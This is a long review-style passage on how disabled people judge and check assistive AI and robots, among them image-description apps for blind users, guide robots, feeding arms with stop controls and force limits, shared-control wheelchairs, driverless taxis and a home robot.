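Bonani and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may have been more favorable because participants gave them aloud to a researcher. A researcher also controlled Baxter in both versions and judged when to correct people, so the robot never led anyone's hand to the wrong piece. People guided by the hand have good reason to follow, but they would probably find such an error harder to notice than a misleading spoken instruction, which they could check against the shape they were holding.

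### How blind people check AI descriptions

Blind people have much more experience checking AI systems that describe photographs than checking robots. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, nearly all of them totally blind, who used such apps at least weekly. The participants advised newcomers to experiment where mistakes would do no harm. One had tried an app in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell.

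Blind people often start by checking whether a description fits what they already know or can feel. One person's app suggested that a package contained ice pops, but the person could feel that it was corn on the cob. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people use Be My AI, an app that answers questions about photographs, for ten days at home and elsewhere. When the app gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, the owner knew that the salad could not be that old.

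This check catches only mistakes that sound implausible. In Alharbi and colleagues' study, an app told a participant to complete some paperwork by October 1st, a plausible date, but the "10/01" on the page meant January 10th. The check can also make people doubt a correct description. A teacher was surprised to hear that there was a vending machine in the staff room, having never encountered one in a school staff room, but a colleague confirmed it.

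People can also check an answer with a second app or device. Conflicting answers show that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe. One participant had two apps describe a room and was left unsure whether an object was a clock or a hat. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two tools tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads one label in ten. A reading they agree on must be right if they never make the same mistake, but it still has a one in ten chance of being wrong if they always do. Asking the same app again, or correcting it, has the same weakness. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study doubted a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked whether it was really $69.99. The app changed its answer, but it may only have repeated his suggestion.

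People are stricter when a mistake would matter more. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) summarises earlier research in which blind people often turned to sighted people for high-stakes tasks. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, participants were happy for the app to identify food and clothes but wanted a sighted person to check medicines. Low-stakes checks were more casual, such as asking the driver picking them up what colour their shirt was.

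Stakes matter, but so does how hard an answer is to check. Some participants accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing machine knobs because they couldn't easily check them. This is worrying for designers of assistive robots because it suggests that people may trust a machine most readily where they are least able to find its mistakes.

A walking robot leaves less time for any of this. P6 in the museum often requested a description just before telling the robot to ask a crowd to move. This was sensible, but the description came from the same front camera as the original alert, and from a similar AI model that might not indicate uncertainty. Asking a bystander would have taken longer but provided a more independent check.

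### What a guide dog can refuse

Guide-dog users already depend on a partner whose view of the street they cannot share. Kamikubo and colleagues explain that the handler keeps track of the route and gives directions, while the dog leads the way around obstacles. The handler also feels the dog's movements through a rigid handle. *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) treats this way of working together as something a robot should preserve. The robot's designers interviewed and observed handlers, then fitted a real guide-dog handle and added buttons for speed and direction. P2, who explained the museum robot's small movements most fully, normally travels with a guide dog. This may have helped her, though one person is not much evidence.

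Trainers also teach guide dogs to disobey unsafe commands. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which reports on a guide robot that researchers designed with a guide-dog user, calls this "intelligent disobedience." If a handler tells the dog to cross when a car is coming, the dog should refuse to move, which alerts the handler to a danger they cannot see. The researchers list this ability as "possible" for their four-legged robot, not as something it already has.

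The museum robot also stops when its user wants to go on, but its stops are much less informative than a dog's. It gave an average of 17 alerts per session, about one every three and a half minutes of walking, though some were repeats for the same obstacle. Most of the unstaged alerts needed no action. A handler can take each refusal seriously if the dog rarely refuses without a good reason, but the user of a robot that stops this often learns to wait and see, or to push on. To be as informative as a dog, the robot would have to stop less often when the way is safe, or give an alert for a dangerous drop that feels different from its alert for a group of visitors.

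Blind people may also not want a robot to overrule them. Participants in Bonani and colleagues' focus groups, which involved 20 people, wanted robots to be predictable, to do only what they were programmed to do, and to be easy to turn off. A robot could meet these wishes and still refuse a dangerous command if the user knew in advance when it would refuse, but this would be harder for a robot that judges danger for itself, as a guide dog does.

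Unlike a guide dog, a robot is not distracted by food or other animals. But passers-by recognise a guide dog and often know to make room for it, while a suitcase-shaped robot looks like luggage. Handlers and dogs also train together. One of Kamikubo and colleagues' participants thought that robot users would need similar training, because "deciding when to speak for yourself and when to rely on the robot" is part of the skill of walking. People learned what the buttons did in half an hour of practice in the museum, but they needed weeks of walking to learn when to use them.

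## When do people trust a robot that feeds or washes them?

People who cannot lift a fork can usually watch a robot feed them, so they can check its actions in a way that a blind person walking with a guide robot cannot. They more often struggle to correct the robot, because many cannot push the arm away and some cannot turn their head. Accepting food from another person can be hard too. A man with quadriplegia who helped researchers at the University of Washington design a feeding robot said that for a long time he would let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me."

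### One bite, step by step

The feeding robot described in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) is an arm with six joints that sits on a wheelchair or a hospital table and holds a fork with a force sensor. Users control it through a web page on their own phone or tablet, using a finger, a stylus, their voice or a mouth joystick.

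At the start of each bite, the arm hovers above the plate and its camera sends a live picture to the web page. The user taps a piece of food. Software draws three possible outlines of that piece, with a dot showing roughly where the fork will go in, and the user picks one or taps again. The robot chooses one of seven ways to spear the food, then lifts the fork to a resting position. If the fork is empty, the user sends it back. Otherwise the user starts the next movement. The arm turns its camera towards the user, locates the face and moves the fork in a straight line towards the mouth. It stops at a distance the user has set and withdraws after the bite.

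| Step | Can the user foresee it? | Can the user see how it went? | Can the user stop or correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the food | Yes, from the outline and dot | Yes, on the screen | Yes, by tapping again |
| Picking it up | Partly, since the robot chooses the method | Yes, by looking at the fork | Yes, by pausing or trying again |
| Moving to the mouth | Partly, since the path depends on finding the face correctly | Yes, but perhaps only as the fork gets close | Yes, if the user can reach a control in time |
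| Taking the bite | Yes, if the fork stays still | Mostly by touch | With difficulty, if the user controls the robot by mouth or voice |
| Withdrawing the fork | Yes, if the user starts the movement | Yes | Yes, by pausing |

The robot normally waits for the user between steps, but users can let it continue automatically. It then checks whether there is food on the fork, approaches when it detects a face at the expected distance, and withdraws when it no longer detects food. This saves the user several taps per bite but makes the fork's movements harder to predict, because a mistaken detection can trigger one.

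The approach to the mouth worries people most. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating before testing a feeding robot of their own. One participant said the robot should not try to feed them while they were turned to look at something. FEAST normally measures the head's position once and stops just outside the mouth, so the user has to lean forward. For people who cannot lean, it tracks the head continuously and puts the food inside the mouth. These users are probably also the least able to pull away if something goes wrong.

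### What stops the fork

Users of the Washington robot can pause the arm whenever it is moving. The web page then offers several options for what to do next, and users can also steer the arm themselves. In some earlier systems the robot controlled the sequence of steps. Nanavati and colleagues had the web page control it instead, so that users could pause, go back or redirect the robot at any time. The researchers also place a separate emergency stop button within the user's reach.

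Two other protections require no action from the user. As the fork approaches the face, the robot abandons the movement if the sensor measures more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple. The limit is 4 newtons for most other movements and higher for spearing food.

The other protection is a watchdog, a program that checks the system 60 times a second. It confirms, for example, that the force sensor and the emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm halts if it receives no all-clear signal for 0.5 seconds, so it also halts if the watchdog itself crashes. A fork moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel another 5 centimetres in that half-second.

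The force limit works only after the fork has touched something, and it is the same for an eyelid as for a lip. Because the sensor is attached to the fork, it also cannot measure pressure from another part of the arm. FEAST detects such pressure by comparing the forces in the arm's joints with those a model predicts. It also stops if it detects a face outside the area where the user's head should be, such as that of a carer standing behind the wheelchair. Its fork is designed to break at a weak point under excessive force.

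Most users have to trust that the watchdog and force limit work, since they can't inspect the software. But a user can test a pause button before the first bite and find out whether they can press it quickly enough.

Being able to stop a robot probably also makes people trust it more. For *Do it my way!*, Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023) recruited 17 people, most of them software engineers in their twenties, to try a simulated feeding arm. In one version they could only watch. In another, they could press a key to stop and retract the arm, and in a third they could also adjust its position before it resumed. The table shows the average ratings of the 15 people in the analysis, on a scale from 1 to 5.

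| | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.37 | 1.83 |
| Stop key | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| Stop key and adjustment | 3.47 | 3.43 |

Most of the increase came from the stop key alone. The arm ran the same underlying program in all three versions, so the program was no more reliable. The stop key made mistakes easier to prevent, which gave people good reason to be more willing to let the arm feed them, but not to believe that it would make fewer mistakes by itself. A single trust rating cannot distinguish that willingness from that belief. The participants also had a keyboard under their hands and no real spoon near their faces, so the results may not apply to someone who has to find a switch with their head.

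Users may also stop a robot that is working safely. In *Study in Spoons*, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues (2026) showed a man with quadriplegia videos of a newer version of the Washington robot feeding people with a spoon. He expected to feel more comfortable with a spoon than with a fork, which he found "a lot scarier with pointy ends coming at your face." But to keep the spoon level, the arm sometimes took odd routes, such as reaching above the person's head. He said he "would have kill-switched immediately." Such a route may be harmless, but a user who did not expect it has no time to check. Rainbolt and colleagues plan to make the arm repeat a few familiar paths.

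### How much should the robot decide?

A robot that makes more decisions saves its user effort but may make more mistakes that the user did not choose. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied this trade-off with ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. They first tried a fully autonomous feeding arm, which needed only to be told which fruit they wanted. They then compared versions that left more to the user:

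- With low autonomy, the robot asked whether to spear the fruit vertically or at an angle, how to present it to the mouth and when to approach. It still carried out the movements by itself.
- With partial autonomy, the robot made one of these three decisions and left the other two to the user.

Participants tried each kind of partial autonomy twice, once without a mistake and once with a deliberate one. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot and answered questions online.

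Neither group had a clear preference for more autonomy. Participants agreed that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, but letting the robot make just one decision did not seem to help. They tended to feel more in control with low autonomy than with a partially autonomous robot that made mistakes, although none of the differences between autonomy levels was statistically significant.

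The study is weak evidence that people don't care how much a robot decides, because a study with ten people could easily miss a moderate preference. The comparison also favoured user control, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any way of spearing the fruit a user chose would work, while the autonomous versions made staged mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that in real life users may choose badly too. The second part of the study left out full autonomy, so participants had to compare the other versions with their memory of it.

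The severity of participants' impairments made more difference. The six participants with greater limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort than the other four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expect more from a robot. They may also have better alternatives. One participant with quadriplegia said that the robot's limitations would not stop him from using it, because it "totally beats going hungry." He has a good reason to rely on the robot, but his answer is little evidence of whether he trusts it.

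### How many mistakes would people accept?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked participants how often they would tolerate mistakes from a more autonomous robot. On average, they would accept mistakes about 30% of the time when the robot picked up food and about 25% of the time when it brought food to the mouth. Nanavati and colleagues cite this study as showing that an 80% success rate in picking up food is enough for practical use, but participants' answers imply a lower threshold of about 70%.

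Participants may not have realised what these percentages would mean over a meal. For someone who eats 30 bites, a 30% failure rate would mean about 13 failed attempts to pick up food, and a 25% failure rate at the mouth about ten failed approaches to the face. Participants had seen only a few mistakes, each of which the robot corrected at its next attempt. Few people would be likely to accept ten failed approaches at every meal, especially if the same mistake kept happening.

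Participants also can't judge mistakes they don't notice. In one staged error, the robot waited an extra five seconds after the person opened their mouth, and nobody recognised this as a mistake. A short delay is harmless, but this result shows that even people watching a robot closely may not know what it was supposed to do.

### Whole meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues tested their robot with five people with motor impairments and a second co-designer, a friend of the man who had wanted to feed himself. That man died before the home trial. Each participant ate a meal of their choice with a researcher in an office, conference room or cafeteria while another researcher monitored the software.

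| User | Food picked up | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 of 19 attempts (79%) | 8 | 1 | D |
| P2 | 24 of 37 (65%) | 2 | 10 | C |
| P3 | 31 of 45 (69%) | 7 | 7 | F |
| P4 | 30 of 34 (88%) | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Co-designer | 14 of 18 (78%) | 3 | 2 | A |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 75% of its attempts. It was much better at bringing food to the mouth, succeeding 94% of the time for P1 and 100% of the time for everyone else. Failing to pick up food is less serious than failing to deliver it, because a missed pickup only delays the user.

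Users solved 47 problems themselves, for example by retrying a movement, and researchers intervened 24 times. But P4, who often had trouble with pop-ups covering the web page, accounted for 22 of the 47. The other users solved 25 problems, and researchers intervened 21 times, so most of these people could not yet have relied on the robot alone.

The usability grades depended on more than how well the robot picked up food. It picked up food about equally well for P1, who gave it a D, and the co-designer, who gave it an A. P3, who gave it an F, already had a way of feeding himself that did much of what the robot did. This fits the earlier finding that people judge a machine partly by how well they can manage without it.

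Five of the six users agreed that they were confident they would remain safe. Their confidence may have depended partly on the researcher who was watching the software and could have stopped the program. The users also tended to rate the robot above their carers for control and independence.

### Ten meals at home

The co-designer then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days. He is paralysed from a high spinal injury and normally depends on carers for every meal. Some days he ate in bed and others in his wheelchair, so the positions of the plate, the robot and his face kept changing. The robot autonomously brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth in six of the ten meals, and autonomously picked up at least 80% of bites in five. For the rest, he combined its autonomous movements with his own steering.

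Poor lighting sometimes made the robot misjudge where his face was. Reflections from his forehead also caused false detections, which he once solved by having a carer put a cap on him. When such adjustments were not enough, he steered the robot to his mouth himself rather than let it approach on its own, because he did not want the fork near his eyes. At first this took many separate movements, but he later worked out a resting position from which he could bring the fork to his mouth by pressing one button to rotate a single joint.

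He also took over when the robot had trouble picking up food. A damaged screw hole had left the camera slightly misaligned. An error of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) at a distance of 10 centimetres would move the fork 5 millimetres off target, enough to make some food roll away. He let the robot move the fork above the food, then paused it and guided it the rest of the way. He said that without that option he would have been frustrated by a robot that "just kept on doing it and doing it."

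This user trusted the robot to approach his face only in some lighting, but he still used it to position the fork when he doubted its aim. This was possible because he could check the face detection before the fork came near him. It would be much more dangerous for a user to discover a false detection only when the fork reached their cheek.

An occupational therapist judged that, with the robot, one man went from depending completely on others at meals to needing only a carer on standby. His experience alone cannot show how most people would respond. He had also helped design the robot and co-written the paper, and he knew much more about how the robot worked than a new owner would.

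### Changing the robot's behaviour by asking

FEAST also lets users type or say what they want changed, and a language model converts the request into new settings. The software accepts only settings within fixed limits, and the only steps it allows users to add are pausing, waiting for a gesture and retracting the arm. A misunderstood request may therefore annoy the user but should not produce a movement outside the range the researchers considered safe.

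Jenamani and colleagues tested the robot at home with two co-authors of the paper, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. It gave them three meals each, including drinks, and wiped their mouths. It picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%) and brought it to the mouth in 70 of 76 (92%). Researchers intervened 18 times, but seven times in the first meal and only once in the last. Many of the interventions resulted from a damaged marker on the mug or a recurring network fault.

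The users found their own ways around some mistakes. When the robot failed to detect that a bite was still on the fork, it went back to the plate for more food. The users told it to spear an empty part of the plate, so the bite stayed on the fork and the robot offered it again. When the user with multiple sclerosis leaned forward to drink, the robot registered the movement as a nod that meant they had finished, and pulled away. This user switched to a button.

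The language model could also misinterpret requests. When the same user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, the model applied this to the fork and the wiping tool as well. The user corrected the change after several attempts, helped by asking the robot about its settings. Both users rated the robot highly for safety but wanted it to be easier to understand. The user with the spinal cord injury pointed out that he could not check the screen while a tool was at his mouth, even if the robot was waiting for him to do something.

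### Mistakes in feeding and bathing

Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, tested how people's trust changes when a robot makes mistakes while feeding or washing them. Ten younger adults (average age 26) tried both tasks at Carnegie Mellon University. Nine older adults (average age 82) tried only feeding, because the researchers could not take the hospital bed and overhead cameras to the older adults' independent living facility.

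In the bathing task, a mobile robot wiped shaving cream off the person's lower leg with a wet cloth. In the feeding task, Obi, a commercial feeding robot, scooped food and brought it close to the person's mouth. Each task had nine trials. The first three went well, and the researchers put three deliberate mistakes in the other six. The bathing robot might stop too soon, smear shaving cream on the mattress or press down on the leg, in which case an experimenter stopped it. The feeding robot might bring an empty spoon, tilt it out of reach, drop food on the person or catch the bowl and fling food at them. Participants could not control the robot. After every three trials, they answered seven questions adapted from Madsen and Gregor's trust scale.

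Younger adults rated the bathing robot as less reliable, competent and understandable after its first mistakes, but their ratings then almost returned to their original level even though the mistakes continued. Their ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed low. Older adults' ratings of the feeding robot did not change significantly.

Wald and colleagues do not know why trust recovered in the bathing task but not in the feeding task. They suggest that people may have considered the bathing mistakes less serious. This is plausible, since leaving some shaving cream on a leg is a smaller failure than flinging yogurt at someone. Although trust ratings for the bathing robot recovered, only three of nine younger adults said they might buy it for an older relative, and four said it was not competent enough to replace a human carer. In comparison, 16 of 19 people across both age groups would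 consider buying the feeding robot.

Wald and colleagues found no significant difference when they directly compared the changes in the two groups' ratings, so the results do not show that older people are more forgiving. Only four of the nine older adults mentioned noticing the feeding robot's mistakes, compared with eight of the nine younger adults. The older adults may therefore have kept some of their trust because they missed the mistakes or did not think them worth mentioning. None of the older adults had experience with robots, while half of the younger ones did, so the effects of age and experience are hard to separate.

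Older adults also tended to judge the robot on other grounds, such as human contact and whether a person would accept it. About 83% of their comments on using or buying it were about such things, compared with 52% of younger adults' comments. Three older adults said they would be comfortable with robotic help only if it reduced a carer's workload or no carer was available.

Neither group is a good substitute for people who depend on this care, because the researchers did not recruit participants specifically for needing help with eating or washing. Someone who can wash their own leg loses little when a robot leaves it dirty, and someone who can pick up a spoon will not go hungry when Obi brings an empty one. A person who depends on the robot might lose trust faster because each mistake does them more harm, but they might also keep using it anyway, as the man who preferred it to going hungry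 probably would. Cleaning a stripe of shaving cream from a shin is also far less intimate than a real bath, which involves parts of the body that many people would not want a robot to touch.

### Control takes effort

Each decision that users keep takes some effort. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' low-autonomy version, users chose the food, how to spear it, how to present it and when the robot should approach, so a 30-bite meal would require 120 choices. Steering the arm the whole way is much harder. One participant, who had access to a similar arm with no autonomous functions, estimated that picking up a single piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, compared with an average of 1.5 minutes for the trials in the study.

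Users seem willing to make a moderate effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, five of the six people in Nanavati and colleagues' first study scored below the usual average of 37 out of 100, and both FEAST users' average scores were also below it. But the trials were short, and the FEAST users had helped develop the robot. After a month of dinners, people may be less willing to make 120 choices.

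Automation can make some users feel less in control, and it can still demand their attention. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed said that pressing a switch and then waiting would make them feel they were no longer in control, but another wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals. One FEAST user set the robot to continue automatically after 100 seconds, then kept watching the countdown while trying to hold a conversation. The co-designer of the Washington robot managed to eat while watching television but not while working, because he had to keep paying attention to the robot and because he types by dictation, which he cannot do while chewing.

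Someone who controls a feeding robot by voice or mouth may be unable to stop it with food in their mouth, so they need another way to do so. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that the robot must also fit in with the conversation when its user eats with others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web page when eating with others. They also tended to feel safer with a slower arm in company, perhaps because they were watching it less, though this difference was not statistically significant.

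Researchers have tried to reduce the effort by having the robot respond to what users already do. The *WAFFLE* (2025) system uses glasses with sensors that detect chewing, speech and head movements. The robot moves forward when the person seems ready and pauses when they are chewing or talking. The table shows how many of 15 people without motor impairments thought the timing was appropriate.

| | Eating alone | Eating in company |
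|---|---|---|
| Robot responds to the glasses | 15 | 13 |
| User opens their mouth as a signal | 15 | 11 |
| Robot feeds at fixed intervals | 8 | 13 |

The glasses worked much better than fixed intervals when people ate alone, but no better when they ate with others. Two people with motor impairments also tried the glasses, and both found the timing appropriate.

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil et al., 2026) reanalysed what people said about WAFFLE and about a robot that changes its speed and distance in response to facial expressions, head movements and gaze. Many felt in control although they gave no commands. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal." But another participant said the robot sometimes failed to notice that they were still chewing, so they had to stay alert. The paper defines a sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour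 meaningfully influences the robot. A user can perceive this influence and still be unable to stop the robot when it misreads a cough. Also, only unimpaired people tested the second robot, and facial expressions may be harder to interpret in people whose condition affects their face.

A sensible compromise is to automate the decisions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as how to spear a piece of chicken, and to let users control when and how fast the fork approaches their face. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants wanted a similar arrangement, in which he would give a single command and then control only the robot's speed. Others will want a different arrangement, or different ones at different times of day. The co-designer enjoyed using the robot at dinner, when he had time to adjust it, but felt rushed at breakfast. One carer said that the co-designer was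 sometimes in too much of a rush for them to set up the robot, so they fed him themselves. He thought this would be reasonable if the setup took too long.

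## What changes when a robot carries its user or works in the home?

A stop button protects people less well when the robot carries them. Pausing a feeding arm only delays the meal, but pausing a robotic wheelchair halfway across a road leaves its user in front of the traffic. Household robots can usually stop safely, but they may work in another room, behave differently after an update, or be controlled by a stranger.

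### Sitting in the robot

Woodward, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Interaction Design Considerations for Trustworthy Language-Capable Robotic Wheelchairs in Virtual Reality*, imagine Alice, who often travels down a long hallway with a robot. The robot has always driven straight on, but one day it turns without warning into a hallway she has never been down. They expect her to be surprised and curious if the robot is a handcart she is following, but frightened if it is a wheelchair she is sitting in. She can let the handcart go and continue by herself, but the wheelchair takes her with it. They call the wheelchair arrangement "paired autonomy" because the user's and the wheelchair's actions directly affect each other.

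Their paper proposes a virtual-reality experiment to test this prediction. People would either ride in a simulated wheelchair or walk beside a simulated robot, and the researchers expect an unexplained turn to damage trust more in the wheelchair. But fear and trust could change separately. Alice may be more frightened in the wheelchair because she has more to lose, and still think it just as likely as the handcart to reach the right room.

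Wheelchair users get good evidence of how the robot drives because they feel every jolt and sharp turn, but that evidence can come too late. Someone who cannot turn their head to look behind a reversing wheelchair may first learn of a kerb when a wheel drops off it.

### Blending two commands

Many robotic wheelchairs use shared control. The software reads the joystick, looks for obstacles with its sensors, works out what it would do itself, and combines the two commands. One simple method is a weighted average:

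movement = (1 − w) × user's command + w × software's command

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can rise as an obstacle gets closer. Suppose a user approaches a doorway slightly off centre and pushes the joystick straight forward to go at 0.8 metres a second. To miss the door frame, the software would slow to 0.4 metres a second and turn left at 20 degrees a second.

| | w | Speed | Turn to the left |
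|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the doorway | 0.25 | 0.7 m/s | 5 degrees a second |
| Close to the doorway | 0.75 | 0.5 m/s | 15 degrees a second |

The wheelchair responds differently even though the user pushes the joystick the same way throughout. This makes its behavior harder to predict and its track record harder to judge. After getting through the doorway cleanly, the user may not know how much of the steering they did themselves.

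Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If the user steers to the right of a post and the software steers equally far to the left, averaging the two equally sends the robot straight into the post. The software therefore has to check the combined movement as well as its own. Obstacle avoidance can also keep users from getting close to something they want to reach, such as a table.

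*CoNav Chair* (2025) compared shared control of a wheelchair with manual and fully autonomous driving inside a building. Shared control led to significantly fewer collisions, and participants considered it safer and more efficient. The researchers had not yet tested it with people who rely on powered wheelchairs. An experienced user may rarely hit anything and find the corrections irritating, while someone with a tremor might benefit more than these participants did. Recruiting such users is feasible, since people with neurological disorders drove set courses for *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021), with and without a module that helps prevent collisions.

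The wheelchair in Mandel's *Smart Wheelchair With Semi And Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2026) has keys for driving manually with or without assistance, for travelling autonomously to a chosen place, and for stopping. Being able to turn the assistance off gives users control, and also lets them drive the same corridor with and without it to find out what the software contributes.

### Package deliveries at Imperial College

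For *Building trust in assistive robotics* (2023), Lingg and Demiris had 27 people at Imperial College London use an autonomous wheelchair to deliver packages to set locations. They made the wheelchair perform well for some participants and badly for others, and gave everyone trust questionnaires before and after. Scores for trust in the robot were significantly higher afterwards, but poor performance gave participants a worse opinion of the wheelchair's behaviour and a worse attitude towards it.

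These results are compatible, because average trust can rise while one group's trust falls. If trust rose by 20 points in the group with the good wheelchair and fell by 5 in an equally large group with the bad one, the average would rise by 7.5. The higher scores therefore don't show that using a bad wheelchair builds trust.

Lingg and Demiris conclude that exposure to the robot is essential to building trust. A before-and-after comparison can't establish this, because everyone used the wheelchair and the study couldn't test whether trust would also grow in other ways, such as through a friend's recommendation. Exposure is also only useful if it brings users' trust closer to how reliable the robot is. Someone whose trust rises after a few smooth trips in a quiet building may be overconfident at the first busy junction.

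*Beyond self-report* (Lingg and Demiris, 2023) describes a second wheelchair experiment with the same kind of task. Of the 29 participants, those who used the well-performing version trusted it more afterwards. The experiment also tested Trusty, a handheld device that records trust continuously, and its readings agreed with the questionnaires. A continuous record could help identify the turn or near miss that changed someone's trust. Many users of powered wheelchairs cannot grip the device, so they would need another version.

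### Passengers in driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi has even less control than a wheelchair user, because there is no joystick. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driverless taxis open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held discussions with 16 blind and low-vision people as they rode around Brisbane in an eight-seat people carrier. To imitate a driverless ride, the human driver did not speak to them. Participants began with a high level of what the researchers call "faith" in driverless vehicles, but wanted information during the ride before they would really trust one.

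This kind of faith is understandable, because most of the participants normally travelled by bus or had a partner, relative or support worker drive them, so they were used to depending on a driver they could not watch. But the study may overstate it, because the researchers played a promotional Waymo video during the opening discussion and an experienced person was driving.

Participants preferred to get information by voice. After the ride, they handled objects that imitated different kinds of touch feedback, such as a small vibrating motor and a heat pad. Ma and colleagues found that touch signals often didn't help unless people could tell what the signals meant and how to respond. The museum robot's users had the same problem when they felt the robot stop but didn't know why.

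Some blind passengers compare driverless taxis with human drivers rather than with an ideal machine. Stanley (2025), who directs advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, wrote after riding in a Waymo, "The sensors on the car did not care that I was blind." She praised a driver that "doesn't discriminate". Not discriminating is a good reason to prefer the taxi, but it isn't evidence of how well the taxi drives. People can also benefit so much from a service that they use it before they fully trust it. In the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, a member recalls choosing print journalism as a career partly because they could not drive to where stories were happening.

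A self-driving taxi can also drive well and still be hard for a blind person to use. *Zoox accessibility and the curb*, by the accessibility company Evinced, describes a ride that Lucy Greco, who is blind, took with Waymo's competitor Zoox. She got no guidance on where to sit or how to start the ride. To start it, she would have had to find a large illuminated button on one of four tablets. Waymo guides its passengers with sound.

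Wheelchair users who cannot board a robotaxi in their own wheelchairs can learn how it performs only from other people. In *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it plans to comply, but expects real equality to take years.

Disabled people also encounter driverless cars as pedestrians. *Navigating Toward AI* (2026), a report by the American Foundation for the Blind, describes experts' concerns about how safely these vehicles behave around disabled pedestrians. A blind person might therefore reasonably trust a driverless taxi as a passenger but distrust it when crossing the road.

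### A humanoid in a practice flat

*User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen et al., 2025) reports how nine wheelchair users in Norway, aged 27 to 78, responded to a household robot called EVE. Eight had a spinal cord injury and one had muscular dystrophy. EVE is 186 centimetres tall, moves on wheels and has two arms with grippers. The tests took place in a hospital room where patients practise living independently.

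EVE first tidied up, pulled down a blind, and poured a bag of crisps into a bowl. It then brought each person a drink in the way they needed. For one man who cannot move his arms, it put a glass with a straw on a stand in front of his face. An operator in the next room was controlling EVE with a virtual-reality headset, although the robot seemed to act by itself. In the last part, participants knowingly called an operator, who spoke through the robot and helped with a task they had chosen, such as picking something up from the floor.

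Participants preferred that the robot work automatically, but accepted a remote operator for emergencies and for tasks it had not learned. All nine said they would trust it, although one wanted a log of remote connections. They were less willing to give it intimate tasks. Those who received personal care said it could never completely replace their carers, and one man ruled out using it for bathroom care.

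EVE sometimes froze or dropped things, but this did not make participants less willing to have it at home. Three of the nine participants said they would accept mistakes that the robot corrected. This tolerance may not be typical. All nine considered themselves better than average with technology, and the researchers acknowledge that people interested in robots may have been more likely to take part. The operators had also practised the tasks, so the tests do not show how well EVE would do by itself.

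One man with little grip strength was unsure when the robot EVE would let go of his glass, because he did not know whether the operators were watching. He wanted it to let go only when he said "ok". If the operator and the program both waited for that signal, he would not need to know which of them was in control.

### Robots that learn after delivery

Manufacturers cannot prepare a robot for every kitchen, so many household robots will have to learn in the home. *Do People Trust Robots that Learn in the Home?* (Moorman and Gombolay, 2022) proposed a study of how watching a robot learn affects people's trust in it. Sixty carers and older people from nursing homes would see a robot that was fully programmed in advance, one that learned by trial and error, or one that learned when a person moved its arm through the task. Everyone would then see the same performance, so any difference in trust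 would come from whether and how the robot had learned.

The plan also made the tasks more dangerous after training. A robot that had learned to pour cold water would pour hot water from a kettle, and one that had learned to hand out multivitamins would hand out pain medicine. Participants could press a stop button when they expected a failure. Success with vitamins is some evidence that a robot can handle pills, but little evidence that it will give the right dose of a drug that can cause an overdose.

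The later *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, by Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, found that people saw robots as less humanlike when the learning method involved the user more. Care partners, who support someone else, rated the robot's performance on the medicine task lower than members of the general public did, and this may be because they know more about what can go wrong with medicines. People also viewed the robot more favourably when they met it in person than when they took part remotely, which is a reason for caution about trust studies based on video.

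*Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* found that people tended to prefer a learning robot and rated its capabilities higher even when it performed worse. Someone who has taught a robot knows which examples it has seen, which is useful evidence about how it works. But they may also give it credit for effort, or for progress they expect but have not yet observed.

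A robot's record also becomes less useful when the robot changes. Guo and Yang's model, which adds up successes and failures, assumes that the robot's ability stays constant. Suppose a user starts with a = b = 2 and gives successes and failures a weight of 1 each. The robot succeeds in 190 of its first 200 tasks, so trust reaches 0.94. An update then cuts its success rate from 95% to 80%. After 20 more tasks with four failures, trust has fallen only to 0.93. At two tasks a day, trust would take about six months to fall to 0.85.

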